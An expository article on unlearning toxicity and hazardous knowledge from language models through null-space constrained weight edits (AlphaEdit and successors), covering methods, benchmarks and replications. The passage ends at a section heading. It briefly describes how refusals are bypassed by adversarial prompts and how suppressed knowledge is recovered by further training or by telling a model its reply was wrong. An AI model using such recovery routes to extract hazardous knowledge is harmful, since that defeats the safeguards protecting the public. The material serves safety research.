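# Null-space constrained edits for removing toxicity and hazardous knowledge from language models

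## What it means to edit toxicity or hazardous knowledge out of a model

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It learns to do this from an enormous body of writing, much of it from the internet. Along with grammar and general knowledge, it picks up abusive language and technical information that could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer system. Developers can filter such material out of the training text, or train the finished model to refuse harmful requests. Neither method is secure. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) point out in *The WMDP Benchmark* that users can restore filtered knowledge by further training, and that adversarial prompts can get around refusals. A third option is machine unlearning, which changes the finished model to remove the unwanted knowledge or behaviour.

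Null-space constrained editing is a form of unlearning that changes selected weights only along directions nearly absent from the network's internal signals on ordinary text. If it works, the model's output stays the same on ordinary text and changes only on the unwanted material.

### The MLP block and its second matrix

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and represents each token as a vector of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and a token's vector at a given layer is called an activation. Each layer adds the outputs of two blocks to this vector. An attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and then an MLP block (multi-layer perceptron, also called a "feed-forward layer") processes each token separately. MLP blocks hold about two thirds of a transformer's parameters,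 according to *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020).

Inside the block, a first weight matrix expands the incoming activation $x$ to a longer vector, typically four times as long. A nonlinear function $\sigma$ then acts on each entry, in many models setting most entries to zero. A second matrix compresses the result to the original length. Leaving out normalisation and constant terms:

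$$k = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}\,x), \qquad m = W_{\text{out}}\,k$$

The model adds $m$ to the token's activation and moves on to the next layer.

Multiplying a matrix by a vector gives a weighted sum of the matrix's columns, so $m$ is a mixture of the columns of $W_{\text{out}}$, weighted by the entries of $k$. Geva and colleagues interpret this as a memory, in which each row of the first matrix detects a pattern in the text and the matching column of the second matrix holds what the model should add when that pattern occurs. They sampled 160 detectors from a 16-layer model and asked graduate students to inspect the 25 text openings that triggered each one most strongly. The students found at least one recognisable pattern for every detector. In low layers the patterns were mostly superficial, such as text ending in the word "substitutes", and in high layers they were more often topics, such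 as television shows. Each layer combines many memories. A typical input activated hundreds per layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every memory in it.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, turned this reading into a way of editing. They treat the whole vector $k$ as the key and the output $m$ as its value, and this is what "key" means in the editing literature: the activation that enters the weight matrix under edit. Collect many keys as the columns of a matrix $K$ and their values as the columns of $V$, and the second matrix is the solution of $W_{\text{out}}K \approx V$. To store a new fact, compute the key $k_*$ that the subject's name produces, find a value $v_*$ that makes the model give the desired answer, and change the matrix so that it maps the one to the other:

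$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad C = KK^{\top}$$

In ROME, the vector $\Lambda$ is proportional to the difference between the desired value and the current one. The matrix $C$ measures how much existing keys use each direction, and its inverse shrinks the change along the directions they use most. ROME therefore already partly protects other memories, and a null-space projection makes that protection strict.

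ROME is a locate-then-edit method, meaning one that finds the layer or weights responsible for an output and changes only those. To locate facts in GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues added noise to the subject of a sentence ("The Space Needle is in downtown ...") and then restored internal states one at a time to see which recovered the correct answer. Over 1,000 facts, restoring the MLP contribution at the subject's last token raised the probability of the answer by up to 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.6 for attention. The strongest effects came from the middle layers. MEMIT, a later method that writes many facts at once across several layers, uses the same key-value view of MLP layers. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) still treats ROME as the representative method.

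Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, call the idea that the matrix stores knowledge "at best, an oversimplification". They traced the grammatical number of English determiners ("this" against "these") to two neurons in BERT, using the same technique that others had used to locate facts. They also proposed that an edit making Rome the capital of Canada should carry over when the question is reversed, so that the model gives Rome as Canada's capital. Edits made with the ROME method fail this test. In their view, the MLP weights hold patterns of token use, which an edit can change for one phrasing but not another.

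This objection applies more to a null-space edit's deletion of unwanted knowledge than to its protection of ordinary text. The protection requires only linear algebra, because if a change $\Delta$ satisfies $\Delta k = 0$, then $(W+\Delta)k = Wk$, whatever $k$ represents. The deletion also requires that the unwanted knowledge depend on the edited matrix and on the keys that the editor collected. If the same information is reachable through another phrasing or another layer, the edit can fail to remove it even when ordinary text is perfectly protected.

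### Two different targets

Toxicity is a behavior that can appear in almost any context. A model can produce an insult in reply to nearly any prompt, on any subject, so toxicity can't be removed by deleting a list of facts. Hazardous knowledge does consist of content, but removing it is difficult because that content also has legitimate uses.

Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, tested whether one method works for both toxicity and hazardous knowledge. On four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, their training objective for hazardous knowledge lowered toxicity by only 2–3%. An objective designed for toxicity, applied to nine layers at once, lowered it by 6–24%. To build the second objective, they trained a linear probe (a simple classifier that reads activations) at each of several layers to find that layer's "toxic direction".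 In Llama-3.1-8B, these directions mostly had cosine similarities below 0.5 with one another, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. A toxic direction found at one layer therefore may not hold at the next. Even the better objective left most of the toxicity in place, so the experiment is stronger evidence that the two targets differ than that a good remedy for toxicity exists.

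For hazardous knowledge, Li and colleagues sort information into three bands. General biology and general computer security should stay, and recipes for weapons should go. The researchers try to remove the band in between, which includes expert-level virology and software reverse engineering, as a precursor to the most dangerous knowledge. Some of this middle band is valuable. For instance, research on viral vectors is used in gene therapy, and knowledge of how attacks work helps people defend networks. In chemistry, the researchers doubted that the benefit of unlearning would outweigh the damage to general ability, and they ran no unlearning experiments.

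### Forget set and retain set

An unlearning method needs examples of what to remove and what to keep. The forget set consists of texts or questions that contain or elicit the knowledge or behaviour to be removed. The retain set is a sample of ordinary text that represents everything else.

Li and colleagues built their biology forget set from research papers in the PubMed database and their cybersecurity forget set from documents on GitHub. Their retain set was Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still uses the WMDP papers and Wikitext in the same roles. For toxicity, Atil and colleagues used toxic sentences from the ParaDetox dataset as the forget set and kept Wikitext as the retain set.

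Both sets are only samples. Nobody can write down every sentence that conveys dangerous virology, so the method has to generalise from some papers to a whole field. The text to preserve is in principle everything the model learned from, but outsiders rarely have that data. For this reason, *EAMET* (2025), a paper on mass editing of facts, approximates the keys to be preserved with random inputs from public datasets.

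The choice of retain sample affects what else the model loses. Li and colleagues had also collected retain sets of harmless biology and computing text, but their method worked better with Wikitext, because text too close to the forget set taught the model the unlearned material again. With Wikitext, however, the model had little training signal to separate dangerous virology from introductory virology, and it lost both. A null-space edit has a similar problem. It can change the model along any direction the retain sample does not use, but a subject missing from the sample may well use those directions.

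Ideally, the unlearned model would be indistinguishable from one trained from scratch on the same data without the forget set, a standard Pan and Wang (2026) state formally in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*. Making that comparison for a large model takes far too much compute, so researchers rely on tests.

### What the tests measure and what they miss

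**Toxicity classifiers.** Researchers usually measure toxicity by giving the model the beginnings of texts to continue, then scoring the continuations with a second model, the classifier. Atil and colleagues used a difficult portion of RealToxicityPrompts, a public set of such beginnings, and a classifier they chose because it generalises better than the alternatives. A toxicity score therefore depends partly on the classifier. It also doesn't measure whether the text makes sense, so gibberish can score as low as polite text.

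The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a benchmark by Li and colleagues, has 4,157 four-option questions: 1,520 on biology, 2,225 on cybersecurity and 412 on chemistry. Guessing scores 25%. Li and colleagues left out sensitive information and asked about its precursors, neighbours and components instead. To check whether results on these questions carry over to sensitive information, they tested two models on 122 biology questions too sensitive to publish. Accuracy was close to that on the public questions both before and after unlearning, which supports the proxy for biology. A high score does not show that a model is dangerous, because the model may be unable to combine the information into a plan. A score of 25% on virology questions may mean that the model never learned virology, or that an edit has scrambled its processing of the questions while leaving the information in the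 weights. A score far below 25% would suggest that some of the information remains, since consistently avoiding right answers requires it.

MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering dozens of academic and professional subjects, and researchers use it to detect lost ability. Its average score can hide large losses in individual subjects. In experiments by Li and colleagues, the average held up while scores in virology and computer security, the subjects closest to the forget set, fell sharply. MMLU is also weak evidence of whether a model can still write. LLMU, one of their baselines, lowered Zephyr-7B's MMLU score from 58.5% to 45.2%, but the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell from 7.33 to 1.00, the lowest possible.

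*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tests unlearning on 200 invented authors, with 20 question-and-answer pairs about each. Experimenters train a model on all the pairs, then try to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. Because the facts are invented, experimenters can also train an ideal comparison model that never saw the forgotten authors. Forget quality measures how closely the unlearned model resembles this comparison model, and model utility measures performance on the remaining authors, real writers and world facts. Maini and colleagues found that none of the methods they tried unlearned effectively. Success on TOFU may also not carry over to hazardous knowledge, because TOFU's facts enter the model in a short, late round of training, whereas hazardous knowledge comes from pretraining, where it is scattered over many documents and tied to other science.

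**Perplexity** measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a perplexity of 10 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. A rise after an edit shows damaged language ability, but an unchanged value shows only that the model still predicts that particular text as well as before. If the test text resembles the retain set, it is also the kind of text on which the method was designed to preserve the model's behavior.

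### Unlearning by further training

The main alternative to editing is fine-tuning-based unlearning, which trains the model with gradients on a loss that rewards forgetting, usually alongside a second loss that preserves the model's behavior on the retain set. Four methods are repeatedly used as baselines.

*Gradient ascent* reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to make the texts in the forget set less probable instead of more probable. The logarithm of a probability has no lower bound, so the weights keep changing long after the model has stopped producing those texts, until its general ability collapses as well.

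*Gradient difference* adds the ordinary training loss on the retain set, so that each step makes the forget set less probable and the retain set more probable. This slows the damage but keeps the unbounded term. In tests on TOFU, *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) found that models still lost much of their utility with this method, and attributed this to the gradient-ascent part.

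*Negative preference optimization*, or NPO, replaces that term with a bounded one. The idea, which *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) introduced as a drop-in fix for gradient ascent, comes from methods that train a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers; NPO keeps only the rejected ones. Let $r$ be the probability that the current model gives to a forget-set answer, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. The loss is the average of

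$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)$$

where $\beta$ is a positive constant. At the start $r = 1$ and the method pushes exactly as hard as gradient ascent. As $r$ shrinks, the loss approaches zero and the push fades, so answers that the model has already stopped giving no longer drag the weights along. The gentler push also removes less: in the comparison by *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025), gradient ascent was the stronger of the two at removing the targeted data.

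*Representation misdirection for unlearning*, or RMU, leaves output probabilities alone and works on activations in the middle of the network. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, write its loss as

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\,\lVert h(x) - c\,u\rVert^2 \;+\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\,\lVert h(x) - h_{\text{orig}}(x)\rVert^2$$

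Here $h(x)$ is the activation at a chosen layer, $u$ a fixed random direction, $c$ a scale, and $h_{\text{orig}}$ the activation in the original model. The first term pushes the activations for hazardous text towards a meaningless point, and the second keeps the activations for ordinary text close to their original values. When the model is asked a virology question, later layers therefore receive noise. Dang and colleagues show that this makes the scores of candidate words more random, which is why RMU models answer such questions wrongly or with nonsense. Li and colleagues describe an earlier version, called CUT, which finds its direction by contrasting the prompts "You are a novice at ..." and "You are an expert at ...". Later work mostly uses the random direction and the name RMU.

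### Removal and suppression

A library that wants to get rid of a book can take its card out of the catalogue or pulp the book. If the staff only remove the card, readers who ask at the desk will hear that the library has no such title, but anyone who walks along the shelves can still find it.

Suppression means that the model no longer shows the information, but someone can still recover it from the model. Removal means that no practical method can recover it. Ordinary tests only question the model, so they cannot tell the two apart. That requires a recovery test, which tries to bring the knowledge back, such as by training the model a little further. A successful recovery proves suppression, but a failed one only makes removal more plausible, because a better attempt might succeed. For example, Li and colleagues found that linear probes on the activations of their unlearned models did barely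 better than chance, yet their method did not prevent the models from relearning the material.

The distinction also applies to toxicity. Atil and colleagues draw on work by Lee and others, who examined a model after training on human preferences had made it less toxic. The weight vectors that promote toxic words were largely unchanged, but small shifts elsewhere in the network had steered activations around them.

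Whether suppressing knowledge is enough depends on who has access to the weights. A company that serves a model over the internet can screen questions, refuse to let customers train the model, or withdraw it. Suppression may be enough in that case, though not reliably, since Pan and Wang recovered some "forgotten" answers just by telling the model that its first reply was wrong. If the weights are public, anyone can download them, read the activations, train the model further on a few relevant documents and share the result, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

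## AlphaEdit: confining an edit to the null space

Several methods for removing toxicity or hazardous knowledge use the mathematics of *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), a method for correcting facts. It is designed to change a model's answer about one subject, such as where the latest Olympic Games took place, without changing its answers about others. The new answer doesn't have to be a fact, so the same equations describe an unlearning edit when the new answer is a refusal, or harmless text in place of an insult.

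### The ordinary editing objective

Let $W$ be the second matrix of an MLP block. An editing method collects the keys it wants to edit as the columns of a matrix $K_1$, and the outputs it wants for them as the columns of $V_1$. It also collects keys from ordinary text, the retained keys, as the columns of $K_0$. The matrix already gives the right outputs for these, so $V_0 = WK_0$. Methods such as MEMIT then look for the change $\Delta$ that minimises

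$$\lVert (W+\Delta)K_1 - V_1\rVert^2 \;+\; \mu\,\lVert (W+\Delta)K_0 - V_0\rVert^2$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. The first term is the error on the new pairs, and the second penalises any change on the old ones. Both are quadratic in $\Delta$, so setting the derivative to zero gives the answer directly:

$$\Delta = R\,K_1^{\top}\left(\mu K_0K_0^{\top} + K_1K_1^{\top}\right)^{-1}, \qquad R = V_1 - WK_1$$

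Each column of $R$ is the change in output that the edit has to produce at one key.

A larger value of the constant $\mu$ preserves the old pairs better but fits the new ones less closely, so edits may fail. Liu, Liu and Li (2026), in *BetaEdit*, doubled MEMIT's usual setting from 15,000 to 30,000. The weights then drifted somewhat less over a long series of edits, but the edits succeeded less often. Small errors on the retained keys also add up over successive edits, and Fang and colleagues show that models can end up producing incoherent text.

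### From the retain sample to a projection

AlphaEdit removes the second term and instead restricts $\Delta$ so that the retained outputs cannot change. That requires $\Delta K_0 = 0$, so every row of $\Delta$ must be perpendicular to every retained key.

For the retain sample, Fang and colleagues follow MEMIT in drawing 100,000 facts at random from Wikipedia, each consisting of a subject, a relation and an object. $K_0$ therefore has 100,000 columns. A matrix that wide is awkward to decompose, so they work with $K_0K_0^{\top}$, which in GPT-2 XL has 6,400 rows and 6,400 columns. Its eigenvectors $u_i$ are perpendicular directions of length 1, and the eigenvalue that belongs to each is

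$$\sigma_i = u_i^{\top}K_0K_0^{\top}u_i = \sum_j (u_i\cdot k_j)^2$$

where $k_j$ runs over the retained keys. The eigenvalue thus measures how much the retained keys use that direction. It is zero only if none of them has any component there, which is also why $K_0$ and $K_0K_0^{\top}$ have the same null space.

In real models the eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero. AlphaEdit therefore discards the eigenvectors with eigenvalues above 0.01 and keeps the rest as the columns of a matrix $\hat{U}$. The projection matrix is

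$$P = \hat{U}\hat{U}^{\top}$$

Multiplying a key by $P$ keeps the part that lies along the unused directions and deletes everything else. Suppose for now that those directions really are unused, so that $PK_0 = 0$. If the method applies $\Delta P$ in place of $\Delta$, then

$$(W+\Delta P)K_0 = WK_0 + \Delta\,(PK_0) = WK_0 = V_0$$

and the block's output on every retained key is the same as before, however large $\Delta$ is. The same holds for any weighted sum of retained keys. A text outside the sample is therefore safe too, provided that its keys lie entirely within the space that the sample spans. And because an unchanged output leaves the input to the next layer unchanged, the method can edit several layers of a model at once. In Llama 3 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, Fang and colleagues edit layers 4 to 8.

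With the retained keys protected by construction, the new objective only has to fit the edits:

$$\lVert (W+\Delta P)K_1 - V_1\rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda\lVert \Delta P\rVert^2 \;+\; \lVert \Delta P K_p\rVert^2$$

The middle term keeps the change small and the solution stable (Fang and colleagues write it with $\lambda = 1$). The last term protects earlier edits, whose keys are the columns of $K_p$. Setting the derivative to zero, and using the fact that projecting twice is the same as projecting once, gives

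$$\Delta P\left(K_pK_p^{\top}P + K_1K_1^{\top}P + \lambda I\right) = R\,K_1^{\top}P$$

and hence the update that AlphaEdit adds to the weights:

$$\Delta_{\text{AlphaEdit}} = R\,K_1^{\top}P\left(K_pK_p^{\top}P + K_1K_1^{\top}P + \lambda I\right)^{-1}$$

$P$ depends on the model and the retain sample but not on the edits, so it can be computed once and reused for every edit. AlphaEdit took 223.2 seconds to make a batch of 100 edits on Llama 3, compared with 222.5 seconds for MEMIT.

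### A worked example

Suppose each key has three entries and the retain sample contains two keys, $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$. Then $K_0K_0^{\top}$ is diagonal with entries 1, 1 and 0. Only the third axis has an eigenvalue of zero, so $P$ keeps the third entry of a key and sets the other two to zero.

An edit is meant to change the output at the key $k = (0.6, 0, 0.8)$ by a vector $r$. Since $k$ has length 1, the smallest change that does this without protecting other keys is $\Delta = r\,k^{\top}$, which gives $\Delta k = r\,(k\cdot k) = r$. This also shifts the output at the retained key $(1,0,0)$ by $0.6r$.

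After projection, only $Pk = (0,0,0.8)$ is available, and the update has to produce all of $r$ from it:

$$\Delta = \frac{r\,(Pk)^{\top}}{\lVert Pk\rVert^2} = r\,(0,\,0,\,1.25)$$

The output changes by $1.25 \times 0.8\,r = r$ at $k$, as intended, and by 0 at $(1,0,0)$. The drawback is that the update is 1.25 times as large.

Now let the edit key be $(0.995, 0, 0.1)$, which overlaps heavily with retained text. The projection leaves a component of only 0.1, so the update must be $r\,(0,0,10)$, about ten times as large as the unprotected one. The outputs for both retained keys still don't change. But if the sample missed a benign text with the key $(0, 0.995, 0.1)$, that text's output shifts by $10 \times 0.1\,r = r$, as much as the output for the edit key.

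| Key | Shift from the unprotected edit | Shift from the projected edit |
|---|---|---|
| Edit key (0.995, 0, 0.1) | r | r |
| Retained key (1, 0, 0) | 0.995r | 0 |
| Retained key (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Unseen benign key (0, 0.995, 0.1) | 0.01r | r |

The last row may be surprising, because the benign key has almost nothing in common with the edit key, so the unprotected edit would hardly have affected it. The projection has moved the damage from text inside the sample to text outside it. The benign key lies very close to the retained key $(0,1,0)$, but this doesn't protect it, because the damage depends on the small part that the two don't share.

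For a single edit, the shift at any other key $k'$ is

$$\Delta k' = r\;\frac{(Pk)\cdot(Pk')}{\lVert Pk\rVert^2}$$

so two texts change together to the extent that they agree in the directions the retain sample leaves free.

### Hazardous knowledge that overlaps with benign science

AlphaEdit does not actually let an update grow tenfold, because the $\lambda$ term penalises large changes. The denominator above becomes $\lambda + \lVert Pk\rVert^2$, and the edit falls short of the wanted change by the fraction

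$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda + \lVert Pk\rVert^2}$$

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derive this result in *AlphaEdit+* and restate it in terms of the overlap $s$, the highest cosine similarity between the edit key and any retained key. They approximate the fraction of the wanted change that the edit misses as $\lambda/(\lambda + 1 - s^2)$. With their value of $\lambda = 0.1$ for one edit, this is about 14% for the key $(0.6, 0, 0.8)$ and about 91% for the key $(0.995, 0, 0.1)$, so the edit with the second key mostly fails. The unseen benign key now shifts by only 9% of $r$, but so does the target. A penalty on size shrinks both changes by the same factor, so it cannot reduce one without reducing the other.

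The cosine measure may understate the problem. A key such as $(0.7, 0.7, 0.14)$ has a similarity of only 0.7 with each retained key in the example, yet about 98% of its squared length lies in the space they span together. With 100,000 retained keys, many edit keys could lie mostly in the retained keys' span without being very similar to any one of them.

Liu and colleagues tested AlphaEdit on facts chosen for high overlap. A combined score for edit success, paraphrases and neighbouring facts fell by 11.82% on average between the lowest and highest levels of overlap. The usual benchmarks are easier because their facts overlap less. Mean overlap was 0.79 in Liu's dataset, 0.53 in the question-answering set ZsRE and 0.23 in CounterFact, a set of deliberately false facts that provides much of the evidence for AlphaEdit.

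Hazardous knowledge is likely to resemble the difficult cases. A question about making a virus spread more easily shares much of its vocabulary and background with a question about tracking the virus through a hospital, so their keys probably share most of their directions. If the retain sample contains the benign question, the projection removes those shared directions from the edit, which can then do little to change the hazardous answer. If the sample omits it, the edit can change the benign answer too. The edit can be both effective and harmless only if the keys for hazardous text have a sizeable component that benign text doesn't use, and no choice of $P$ can create that component.

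AlphaEdit+ deals with overlap by loosening the constraint. It lets the edit use protected directions one at a time, starting with the least used, for as long as the fit improves. On the high-overlap facts, this raised the share of successful edits in GPT-2 XL from 78.67% to 98.69% without lowering the score for neighbouring facts. However, that score was only about 23% with either method, which left little room for damage to show. In an unlearning edit, benign text would use the released directions, if only slightly.

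The formula for $\Delta k'$ also implies that an edit has no effect on a question whose projected key is perpendicular to that of the edited question, even if both ask for the same thing. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, edited facts in Llama 3.1 8B in English and then tested them in other languages. With AlphaEdit on CounterFact, the new answer was more probable than the old one in 97% of cases in English and 90% in German, but in only 54–59% in Hindi, Urdu and Chinese. Keys in the distant languages aligned poorly with the English ones, but the larger obstacle was that the output change needed in those languages pointed in a different direction from the English one. These edits wrote new facts, and erasing an answer may carry over differently, but an English-only forget set is a weak basis for expecting removal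 in Urdu.

### What AlphaEdit achieved

Fang and colleagues tested the method with 2,000 edits, applied in batches of 100, on Llama 3 8B, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion). A typical edit from the CounterFact dataset changes the model's answer about where Acolman Municipality is from Mexico to Poland. Efficacy is the share of edits after which the model assigns a higher probability to the new answer than to the true one. Specificity is the share of related prompts, such as where Guadalajara is, for which the true answer remains more probable.

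| Model | Method | Efficacy (%) | Specificity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | unedited | 7.85 | 89.48 |
| | MEMIT | 65.65 | 51.56 |
| | AlphaEdit | 98.90 | 67.88 |
| GPT-J | unedited | 16.22 | 83.11 |
| | MEMIT | 98.55 | 63.64 |
| | AlphaEdit | 99.75 | 75.48 |
| GPT-2 XL | unedited | 22.23 | 78.53 |
| | MEMIT | 94.70 | 60.50 |
| | AlphaEdit | 99.50 | 66.39 |

AlphaEdit's headline result is an average gain of 36.7%. In the abstract, this is the improvement to existing locate-then-edit methods from adding one line of code for the projection, but in the introduction it is the gain over the best competing methods. The detailed results contain different averages. AlphaEdit beat the best baseline by 12.54% in efficacy and 16.78% on paraphrased prompts. Adding the projection to MEMIT and two other editors improved their editing scores by 28.24% and their general ability by 42.65%. The gain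 also varies by model. AlphaEdit added about one point on GPT-J, where MEMIT already succeeded with 98.55% of edits, but it added 33 points on Llama 3.

After 3,000 edits with AlphaEdit, Llama 3 performed about as well on six language tasks, including MMLU, as it had before editing. The scores of models edited with the competing methods were falling towards zero by 2,000 edits. AlphaEdit also kept the generated text readable. After an edit placing Lower Assam in Romania, GPT-2 XL edited with MEMIT repeated "Mediterranean" and "Marine" over and over. The same model edited with AlphaEdit wrote fluent travel advice about Bari, which it called "the capital of Romania".

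The specificity column is the best evidence here on overlap. Guadalajara and Acolman are different subjects that the model handles in a similar way, roughly like benign and hazardous virology. Even with 100,000 retained facts, Llama 3's specificity fell by nearly 22 points, so the projection did not protect many of the nearest neighbours.

Fang and colleagues also reduced the retain sample to a tenth of its size. Efficacy on Llama 3 fell slightly, from 98.90% to 95.21%, but specificity fell more, from 67.88% to 56.12%. A high removal score for a safety edit therefore does not show that the retain sample was good enough to protect the model's other knowledge.

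### Leakage through the approximate null space

The proof that retained outputs do not change assumes $PK_0 = 0$, which is only approximately true in practice. Liu and colleagues point out in the BetaEdit paper that $K_0K_0^{\top}$ usually has no zero eigenvalues. There are far more retained keys than dimensions, so the keys usually span the whole space, and the exact null space contains only the zero vector. AlphaEdit can make edits only because its threshold treats small eigenvalues as zero.

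The worked example shows how this lets changes through. Add the benign key $(0, 0.995, 0.1)$ to the retain sample. The three retained keys now span the whole space, so an exact projection would forbid every edit. But the smallest eigenvalue is about 0.005, which is below the threshold of 0.01, so $P$ still keeps that direction. An edit at $(0.995, 0, 0.1)$ then shifts the benign key by half of $r$ even though it is in the sample, and shifts $(0,1,0)$ by the same amount the opposite way. Real keys differ in scale from these, so the size of the leak is not typical, but it arises in the same way. In general, if $\tau$ is the threshold,

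$$\lVert \Delta P K_0\rVert^2 \le \tau\,\lVert \Delta P\rVert^2$$

A low threshold keeps the leak small relative to the update, but the leak can still be large because overlapping edits need large updates and many edits add up to a large total update. Lowering the threshold further leaves fewer directions in which to edit.

Liu and colleagues measured the leak as the total change in output on the retained keys. Over 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit's leak grew steadily and was often larger than MEMIT's, even though AlphaEdit was designed to have none. The design explains this result. MEMIT penalizes changes to retained outputs, while AlphaEdit omits this penalty because the projection was supposed to make it unnecessary. Leaks can also compound across layers, because a changed output in layer 4 changes the keys that reach layer 5, and AlphaEdit computes layer 5's projection in advance.

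They then ran much longer series, making one edit at a time instead of batches of 100 and using a stricter test that required the new answer to be the model's top prediction. After 5,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3, AlphaEdit's success rate was zero. MEMIT, to which they had added AlphaEdit's term for protecting earlier edits, scored 87.1%, but it also fell to zero by 10,000 edits. The comparison suggests that this term accounts for a good part of AlphaEdit's stability. GPT-J was much more robust, and AlphaEdit still succeeded on 82.6% of edits after 10,000.

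BetaEdit keeps AlphaEdit's projection but puts the penalty on retained outputs back into the objective. It also recomputes $P$ every 1,000 edits so that the protected space includes earlier edits. With both changes, Llama 3 reached 73.2% success after 10,000 CounterFact edits and scored 57.4 on MMLU, close to its score of 60.1 after 300 edits. Without either change, success fell to zero and MMLU to 10.0 by 5,000 edits. The model also collapsed when the penalty was weak, while a very strong penalty blocked the edits.

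The paper also reports a limitation that matters more for unlearning than for correcting facts. These editors take their key at the last token of the subject's name, and in CounterFact nearly every edit has a different subject. When Liu and colleagues took the key at the last token of the prompt instead, success on Llama 3 after 300 edits dropped from 96.8% to 54.7%, and after 2,000 edits the model was useless. Many prompts end in the same word, such as "is", so the edits interfered with one another. In unlearning, a passage from a virology paper has no single subject to take the key from, and an insult may not have a subject.

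The protection can also fail after editing. *FedAlphaEdit* (Sugawara and Okada, 2026) considers several institutions that each edit the same model with AlphaEdit and then merge their updates using a weighting scheme designed for MEMIT. Each update lay almost entirely within the null space, but up to 14% of the merged update, measured by size, lay outside it. Edit success on GPT-2 XL was 17.4 points lower than when all the edits were made in one place. Simple averaging would have preserved the constraint, as does the merging rule Sugawara and Okada derive.

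### The 2026 replication

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reran the released code on the original three models. With 2,000 edits, they obtained nearly the same efficacy, paraphrase and specificity scores. Efficacy on Llama 3, for example, was 99.25%, against the published 98.90%. They could not reproduce the scores for generated text, partly because the code mishandled prompts of different lengths, which affected unedited models too. Replacing the faulty function brought the unedited models closer to the published scores, but the edited models still wrote incoherently. They could not determine whether the code or the editing caused this. The reproduced scores all compare the probabilities of given answers, so a model could score well without being able to write coherently.

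AlphaEdit's gains were uneven on newer models. It worked very well on Qwen2.5-3B, where efficacy on CounterFact rose from 15.65% to 99.80% and specificity fell by only four points. It also worked on two small Llama 3.2 models. On Gemma-2-2B, efficacy reached only 45.25%, and accuracy on the edited ZsRE questions fell from 10.85% to 0.43%. Suresh and Hariharan attribute this to a normalisation step that Gemma-2 applies to the MLP block's output before adding it to the activation. This step can distort the intended change, but it cannot undo exact protection, since an unchanged output is still the same after rescaling. AlphaEdit also had almost no effect on Phi-3, but that result is hard to interpret because the unedited model gave "Paris" and "Berlin" about equal probability as the capital of France, so the test was near chance from the start.

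The original tests of general ability stopped at 3,000 edits, and Suresh and Hariharan continued to 10,000. They added BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, and XSTest, which mixes unsafe requests that a model should refuse with harmless ones that merely sound unsafe. The F1 scores for Llama 3 8B, on a scale from 0 to 1, were:

| Edits | MMLU | BoolQ | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
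| 3,000 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| 5,000 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 6,000 | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.33 |

These figures mostly support the original claim up to 3,000 edits. The exact breaking point is uncertain because the replication's CounterFact scores are erratic at high edit counts. GPT-J's efficacy dropped to 48% at 5,000 edits but was back at 98% at 10,000. Suresh and Hariharan could not explain this, and it may be an artefact. However, Llama 3 8B was badly damaged after several thousand edits in both their replication and the BetaEdit experiments.

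Smaller models can lose general ability after far fewer edits. In Llama 3.2 3B, the MMLU score fell from 0.54 to 0.16 after 1,000 edits, yet efficacy after 2,000 edits was 97.45%. The usual editing measures missed this damage, which showed up only in a separate test of general ability. A safety edit with a few hundred targets would be well within the range where Llama 3 8B was stable, but that range evidently doesn't apply to every model.

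The loss of refusals may be the most awkward result for anyone who wants to use the method for safety. All four models that Suresh and Hariharan tested ended up with an F1 score of 0.33 on XSTest. A model would get that score by treating every request alike, if half the requests were unsafe and F1 were averaged over the two kinds. The edited models had therefore probably stopped distinguishing unsafe requests from harmless ones, although Suresh and Hariharan read the similar scores as a sign that refusal behaviour is relatively robust. A retain sample of Wikipedia facts contains no examples of refusing, so the edit can change any direction that refusals use and encyclopedic facts do not.

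## DINM: finding a toxic layer and editing it

ROME and AlphaEdit take their key from the name of a subject, which an insult or a harmful request may not have. *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposed an early way round this problem, called DINM (Detoxifying with Intraoperative Neural Monitoring). DINM compares a safe and an unsafe answer to the same request, picks the layer where the two differ most, and trains part of that layer to give the safe answer. It is a locate-then-edit method, but it has no projection matrix. It only penalises changes to ordinary answers, so it cannot rule them out. *EVA* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the key-value update and uses a harmful word such as "hack" in place of the subject.

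### The SafeEdit benchmark

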